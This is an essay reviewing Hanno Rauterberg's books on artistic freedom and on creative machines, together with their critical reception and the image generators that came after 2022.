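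The case fits his account of online outrage less well. It began with a letter from students to the rectorate, and the college settled it through its committees. The fury came later, largely from outside the college. In *Bildungseinrichtungen zwischen Verantwortung für demokratische Öffentlichkeit und Medialisierung* (2019), Hemberger, who teaches at the college, describes three years of excessive media coverage and complains that the hype hid the serious questions about art in a democratic public. If hurt feelings turned a local dispute into a national one, many of the people hurt were defenders of the poem. Rauterberg's emotional communities should include them too, but his introduction describes the sensitivities of minorities in far more detail.

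### Reviews and the closing claim

The early reviews that the publisher, Suhrkamp, chose to quote were friendly. On its page for *How Free is Art?*, the novelist Eva Menasse names it her book of the year and praises it for helping people to think "more dispassionately". Matos Oliveira calls the essay incisive. He credits Rauterberg with connecting the disputes to the condition of liberal society, and with adding enough examples to each chapter for readers to see what the cases have in common. He finds the essay most polemical where it counts traditionally liberal and left-wing forces among the opponents of free art, but he doesn't really contest this. Matos Oliveira also describes the Gomringer affair as censorship. Rauterberg avoids the word for this case, but he is partly responsible for the confusion because he writes of a "censorship from below" elsewhere in the introduction.

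Schneider (2022), in *Freie Rede*, is much more critical, objecting that Rauterberg rejects identity politics wholesale without asking what causes it. He argues that people who have suffered discrimination did not choose to stand apart as something special. Others first lumped them together, and they are trying to get rid of such labels. He also suspects that the "general" interest Rauterberg defends against particular ones is an ideal construction, and that a real conversation with the critics might reveal this. Rauterberg does report their view that artistic freedom has served the privileged, but in the introduction he gives it only a few sentences before turning to the damage he thinks it does.

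Rauterberg describes free art and social progress as allies until their recent split, but Al-Hefel argues that the alliance broke in the nineteenth century. The middle classes had hoped that art, newly free from church and guilds, would help people develop in every direction. Then industrial capitalism undermined the conditions that allowed individuals to be independent, and the avant-garde arose from this crisis. Al-Hefel places the break at the failed revolutions of 1848. In Karl Marx's interpretation, the working class then entered history as the counterpart of the bourgeoisie and could no longer expect bourgeois freedom simply to keep growing. Rauterberg also mentions 1848, but in connection with Prussia and free art as "an element of national education".

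This is a real gap in the book. Rauterberg had written at length in 2015 about what money does to art, but here he expressly treats the economic side of artistic freedom as secondary. But the objection doesn't refute his narrower claim. Capitalism was already old in the 1970s, when the left still wanted art without limits, so it can't by itself explain why some progressives were asking museums to take down paintings forty years later.

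Near the end of the book, in a passage that Schneider quotes, Rauterberg writes that art must remind people that its freedom "is different from the economic, political, social" kind. Art's strength, he says, is the imagination, which needn't be considerate and may be wasteful. If that is right, the lack of freedom elsewhere is no argument against free art. Al-Hefel asks whether this difference makes free art a painful reminder that the rest of society is still unfree. Schneider thinks it is a mistake to separate the two kinds of freedom, since even the most unpolitical art depends on economic, political and social conditions. Rauterberg partly concedes this in his introduction, where he notes that artists have to be able to afford their freedom.

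The claim is easier to defend in law. The German constitution guarantees free opinion and free art in separate paragraphs, and the jurists Christoph Möllers and Nils Weinberg also hold that artistic freedom is more than freedom of opinion, according to Knipphals (2026), in *Buch über Schutz der Kulturinstitutionen*. But Rauterberg also wants the public to value art that has no duty to show it consideration, and he offers little to persuade people who feel that this freedom has harmed them.

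## How did Rauterberg come to write about creative machines, and what is the argument?

*Die Kunst der Zukunft* appeared in 2021, three years after the essay on artistic freedom. In the introduction, Rauterberg explains what he wants to know about computers but not how he came to the subject. His earlier work suggests a reason, since in 2015 he had argued that artists were giving up their autonomy, and the 2021 book extends this diagnosis to everyone. He believes digital technology is producing a "post-autonomous individual".

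A computer could hardly count as an artist as long as people believed that art comes from a free person with something of their own to express. It can be considered one once artists are happy to work to order. Rauterberg writes that computers have no interests and work on whatever someone assigns them, and the same could be said, unkindly, of the commissioned artists in his 2015 book. This link is an inference. He may also have taken up the subject simply because he edits an arts section and machine-made pictures were art news by 2021. Christie's had sold *Edmond de Belamy*, a blurry portrait generated by a program, for $432,500 in 2018.

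### The sculptor and the schoolchildren

The book opens with Pygmalion, the sculptor in Ovid's *Metamorphoses* who carves a life-sized woman from ivory and falls in love with her. He kisses the statue, dresses it and brings it presents until it grows warm and begins to live. Rauterberg sees this as fulfilling an old hope that the world might love people as dearly as they love it. He thinks engineers now have the same dream about computers, and that their customers are already under the spell, since many of them stroke their phones more often than their loved ones.

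Rauterberg builds the book on the Pygmalion effect, psychologists' name for the power of expectation. Fridges, toothbrushes and cars are now promoted as intelligent, and he compares this to telling children they are about to become cleverer. He cites an American experiment in which, as he tells it, psychologists whispered to pupils that they expected a leap in performance, and the pupils' IQs rose enormously.

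In the actual experiment, published in 1968, the psychologist Robert Rosenthal and the school principal Lenore Jacobson misled the teachers. They said a test had identified certain children who were about to bloom, but they had picked about a fifth of the pupils at random. Nobody told the children. Clear gains in IQ appeared only in the first two school years, and psychologists have argued ever since about how large the effect is.

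Correcting the mistake helps Rauterberg's argument, because neither a toaster nor an ivory statue can hear encouragement. If expectations influence the people around a pupil, they can also influence the people around a machine, who may invest in it, trust it with more decisions or talk to it as if it understood. The machine may even improve, because the expectation attracts money and engineers. But expecting something isn't enough to bring it about. It isn't enough in Ovid either, where Venus brings the statue to life after Pygmalion prays to her, though Rauterberg leaves her out of his retelling.

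Rauterberg says he is interested in what technology means to people and how it changes the way they think, feel and see themselves, rather than in the technology itself. Steam and petrol engines mechanized life and often made people into cogs, he writes, but these machines had bodies. Digital machines don't rattle or give off soot. They offer at most a user interface, and hardly anyone knows the algorithms that guide their life, let alone understands them. That makes it easy to imagine a spirit inside the machine. This description fits the experience of using a phone better than that of living next to a data centre, with its cooling fans and power lines.

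Rauterberg also thinks that AI succeeds because it joins things that modernity kept carefully apart, and that both its missionaries and its prophets of doom overlook this. He turns to art because the opposites of mathematical calculation and wild speculation meet most openly there.

### From computer poems to the machine as artist

In 1959 Theo Lutz, a student in Stuttgart, had a computer combine words from Kafka's *The Castle* at random. Rauterberg quotes a line from these "stochastic" texts: "Not every village is deep." A few years later the artist Nam June Paik built Robot K-456, which Rauterberg calls the first non-human action artist, and in 1968 the London exhibition "Cybernetic Serendipity" celebrated the computer's influence on all the arts. He thinks the charm of such work usually wore off quickly. The machines reshuffled sounds, pictures or phrases people had fed into them, and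 an artist still controlled them from a distance. He says the movement faded amid its own enthusiasm before it reached the collections of the big museums.

The enthusiasm returned as digital technology spread, especially since the turn of the century. Some artists use programs to generate images and ideas, some like the technology's futuristic feel, and others critically examine the algorithms that shape so much of life. Rauterberg sees a new ambition among programmers at universities, in studios and in Silicon Valley. They want the computer to know for itself what art means, and no longer to be only an instrument or a playmate.

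Two works from the years before the book show the difference. Gerhard Richter's window in Cologne Cathedral consists of 11,500 glass squares in 72 colours. Richter arranged them with a random generator, as Thomas Schleper (2021) recounts in *Vorsicht, Kunst! Anmerkungen zu einem Premiumprädikat* ("Careful, Art!"), but the window is still his work. *The Next Rembrandt*, which Microsoft, Delft University of Technology and two Dutch museums produced in 2016, has no such author. As the philosopher Dieter Mersch (2025) describes in *Kann KI Kunst?* ("Can AI Do Art?"), the program separated the colour layers of 346 paintings attributed to Rembrandt pixel by pixel, measured the geometry of the faces and isolated the mouths and eyes. The result is a portrait of a bearded man with a large hat and a white collar, 3D-printed on plastic. People still had to choose Rembrandt, supply the paintings and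 decide which result to show.

Rauterberg compares the programmers' goal to *Earthrise*, the photograph of the Earth that the Apollo 8 crew took from lunar orbit in 1968. It let people see their planet from outside. He argues that any good work of art does something similar, because it steps back from immediate reality. A computer that produced such a work would therefore have stepped outside its own existence as a machine.

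The ambition to build creative machines is older than Rauterberg suggests. The British painter Harold Cohen worked from the early 1970s until his death in 2016 on AARON, a program that made drawings by itself, and often discussed whether it could be called creative. At the time, however, no large industry wanted such programs to count as creative. According to *Future Art* (2021), Suhrkamp's English notice for the book, artificial creativity is now the "new key objective", and digital corporations see the machine-made Rembrandts as just the beginning.

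### A category error and a resemblance

Rauterberg begins with the case against the creative machine. A computer has no body and no feelings, so it is hard to see how it could convey love or terror. It can't know the fear of death, because it can break but not die. It obeys unambiguous rules and works strictly with probabilities, while art deals in the improbable and in illusion. Anyone who tries to program this illusion mathematically makes what he calls a category error, like asking what a number weighs.

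He admits that AI's ignorance of what art is doesn't count for much by itself, since most people don't know either and philosophers struggle to define it. But computers, he writes, don't struggle with the question, and they have so far written no philosophical or sociological books about art. Language models now write such texts on request, so that part of his argument no longer holds. It is harder to tell whether they struggle with the question, since a finished text doesn't show it.

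Rauterberg is wrong about how computers handle ambiguity. He writes that a computer's transistors have only the states zero and one, and that when both apply at once, the computer can do little but crash. A contradiction can stop a badly written program, but computers have long represented uncertainty with numbers. An image recognition program may assign a blurred picture of an animal a 0.6 probability of showing a dog and 0.4 of showing a cat. The zeros and ones only store those figures. Rauterberg himself says in the next paragraph that computers work with probabilities.

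Mersch, who does not admire machine art, writes that image programs are based on statistical methods, and he devotes a section to probability as a way of handling vagueness. One of his examples is Alexander Mordvintsev's *Deep Dream* series of 2015, made with a type of network designed mainly to recognize images. Dogs, cats and other animals merge in these pictures because the program combined features of both animals where a shape could be either.

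The remark about the improbable has held up better. Mersch finds that programs that turn text into images tend to produce clichés, such as vast empty landscapes with a lonely figure gazing at them, or the central perspective familiar from computer games. One would expect this of a program that has learned which pictures usually go with which words. But users can push it towards stranger results, and lonely figures in landscapes are also common in human painting.

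After calling the project illogical, Rauterberg looks for what art and computers have in common and finds it in their lack of a fixed purpose. A chainsaw is for sawing, but a computer, like a painter's canvas, has no set use until somebody imagines one. He connects this with Immanuel Kant's idea that beauty has the form of purpose without an actual purpose. He also points out that both operate in a reality that isn't life itself. Art can't bake a cake, but it can make an ideal one out of words or pictures, and a computer likewise turns physical things into signs.

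The computer is open in this way. Alan Turing described in 1936 how a single machine could carry out any computation, given the right instructions. But a canvas is also open to every possible picture, and nobody expects it to paint. The comparison explains why artists find computers useful, but it doesn't support the programmers' conclusion that we should regard a computer as the artist. Kant's idea doesn't support that conclusion either, because it concerns how people judge a beautiful object. A payroll program has a definite purpose, even if the computer running it could do something else.

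Rauterberg can accept most of this, because he claims only that the resemblance makes the dream attractive. He thinks that merely trying to combine art and calculation changes how people see the computer. Clever and wealthy people evidently think it can become something else, and their confidence has effects whether or not it is justified. The dream also changes how people see themselves, because anyone who asks what a machine would need to be an artist has to say what a human artist has.

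This makes the thesis difficult to refute, since engineers' failure to build a creative machine would not count against it. Evidence against it would have to come from how people treat computers and think of themselves. Rauterberg's history of ideas can explain where a wish comes from, but it can't show how many people share it.

### Mind, technology and society

All four chapter titles contain a compound of *selbst*, "self". They pair art with self-overcoming, mind with self-determination, technology with self-pacification and society with self-redemption. In the second chapter, Rauterberg returns to the loss of autonomy and argues that contemporary creative life is discarding authenticity as well. The modern camera illustrates this. He has described it as a highly bred computer that adjusts reality to its programmers' ideal and encourages people to treat the photograph as raw material.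 Someone who then edits the picture until it matches an inner image is being creative, but would find it hard to say which part of the result is their own. On this account, post-autonomous creativity is part of everyday life for anyone with a phone.

The third chapter, the longest at more than sixty pages, is about how art brings humans and machines into a harmonious alliance. The German word for self-pacification, *Selbstbefriedung*, is two letters short of the word for self-gratification, and the wordplay is almost certainly deliberate, since the book begins with Pygmalion. Rauterberg argues that machines seem more civilized the more they appear to be gifted, artist-like beings, so art brings technology closer to people. Schleper quotes him as adding that the thought of machines understanding art becomes more comforting as people themselves become more like machines, a comfort that doesn't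 depend on the machines becoming any safer or kinder.

The reaction to image generators since the book came out partly contradicts the idea that apparent creativity reassures people. It may still reassure those who enjoy the pictures, but many illustrators feel threatened precisely because the results look creative, and because companies trained the programs on artists' work without asking. In January 2023 three American artists sued the makers of Stable Diffusion and Midjourney over this.

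In the last chapter, Rauterberg argues that surveillance capitalism needs artists' utopias. The term, which the American scholar Shoshana Zuboff made popular, refers to businesses that collect data about people's behaviour and profit from predicting it. The idea of a creative machine is useful to such businesses because it sounds much nobler than an advertising system. Rauterberg had seen something similar in 2013, when Deutsche Bank used hundreds of artists to make itself look open-minded.

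Rauterberg worries about what happens when people start to believe that machines can be creative. Suhrkamp asks whether algorithms will become "the new creative deities" and make politics redundant. Rauterberg has described the underlying belief as being that only the machine still knows the way out of the crisis, so people have to entrust themselves to it. Creativity matters because an ordinary calculating machine can only find the best route to a goal that somebody else has set. Politics is largely a dispute about the goals, and it needs people who can imagine how things might be different. If a machine seems able to do that too, deciding through voters and parliaments can look slower and worse than letting the machine decide.

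The best reply is in Rauterberg's own first chapter. If computers have no interests and work on what someone assigns them, the person or company assigning the work still has interests. Handing a decision to the machine would move the political dispute to who sets the machine's task. The danger he describes is real to the extent that people forget this.

### The reception and the generators since 2022

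The *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* reviewed the book favourably, judging by the lines quoted by its publisher, Suhrkamp, which would naturally choose praise. The reviewer, Günter Hack, calls Rauterberg a knowledgeable curator who takes readers on "a walk through a network that functions as a museum of itself". Hack found it refreshing that Rauterberg places digital art among the historical strategies of the avant-gardes and doesn't present it as disruption in the economist Joseph Schumpeter's sense, in which new industries destroy old ones. This approach creates a tension in the book. Rauterberg announces an epochal change that is shaking the order of modernity, but the precedents he finds for the creative machine make that change look less epochal.

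Schleper used the book the year it came out, in an essay on what might be endangering art. He names the loss of an agreed canon, an economy in which everyone is expected to be creative, and the prospect of creative computers. He takes from Rauterberg the idea that digital machines might surprise people and give them distance from the world, as art does. Then he asks whether they would also protect and console people, or criticize the way things are. Schleper treats the creative machine more as a forecast than Rauterberg does in his introduction, which is mainly about the wish for such a machine.

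The book predates the image and text generators that came into wide use from 2022. At the start of that year, the people making pictures from written descriptions were still mostly artists and researchers who liked to experiment. By the autumn, when the University of Applied Arts Vienna began the series in which Rauterberg spoke about the future of art, the big companies had turned the technology into a product and anyone could download a free version. Also that year, Jason Allen won first prize for digital art at a Colorado competition with *Théâtre D'Opéra Spatial*, a space-age opera scene he had generated with Midjourney.

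Allen announced that art was dead and that humans had lost. But by his own account, as Mersch reports, he needed at least 624 text prompts. He then edited the picture in Photoshop and enlarged it with another program. The prize went to him, not to Midjourney. In this case, the computer had become a far more powerful instrument, but not the independent artist that the programmers Rauterberg describes had dreamed of.

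Mersch's own book takes the approach that Rauterberg declined. He examines the mathematics inside the programs because he thinks the look of the images depends entirely on it. He also measures the images against a strong concept of art as a form of thinking, and finds them decorative and closer to design. Rauterberg leaves the definition of art open and studies the longing. Yet Mersch, too, writes that the pictures are less interesting than the technical need for them, which he thinks reveals more about the oddities of the age than the pictures' triviality would suggest.
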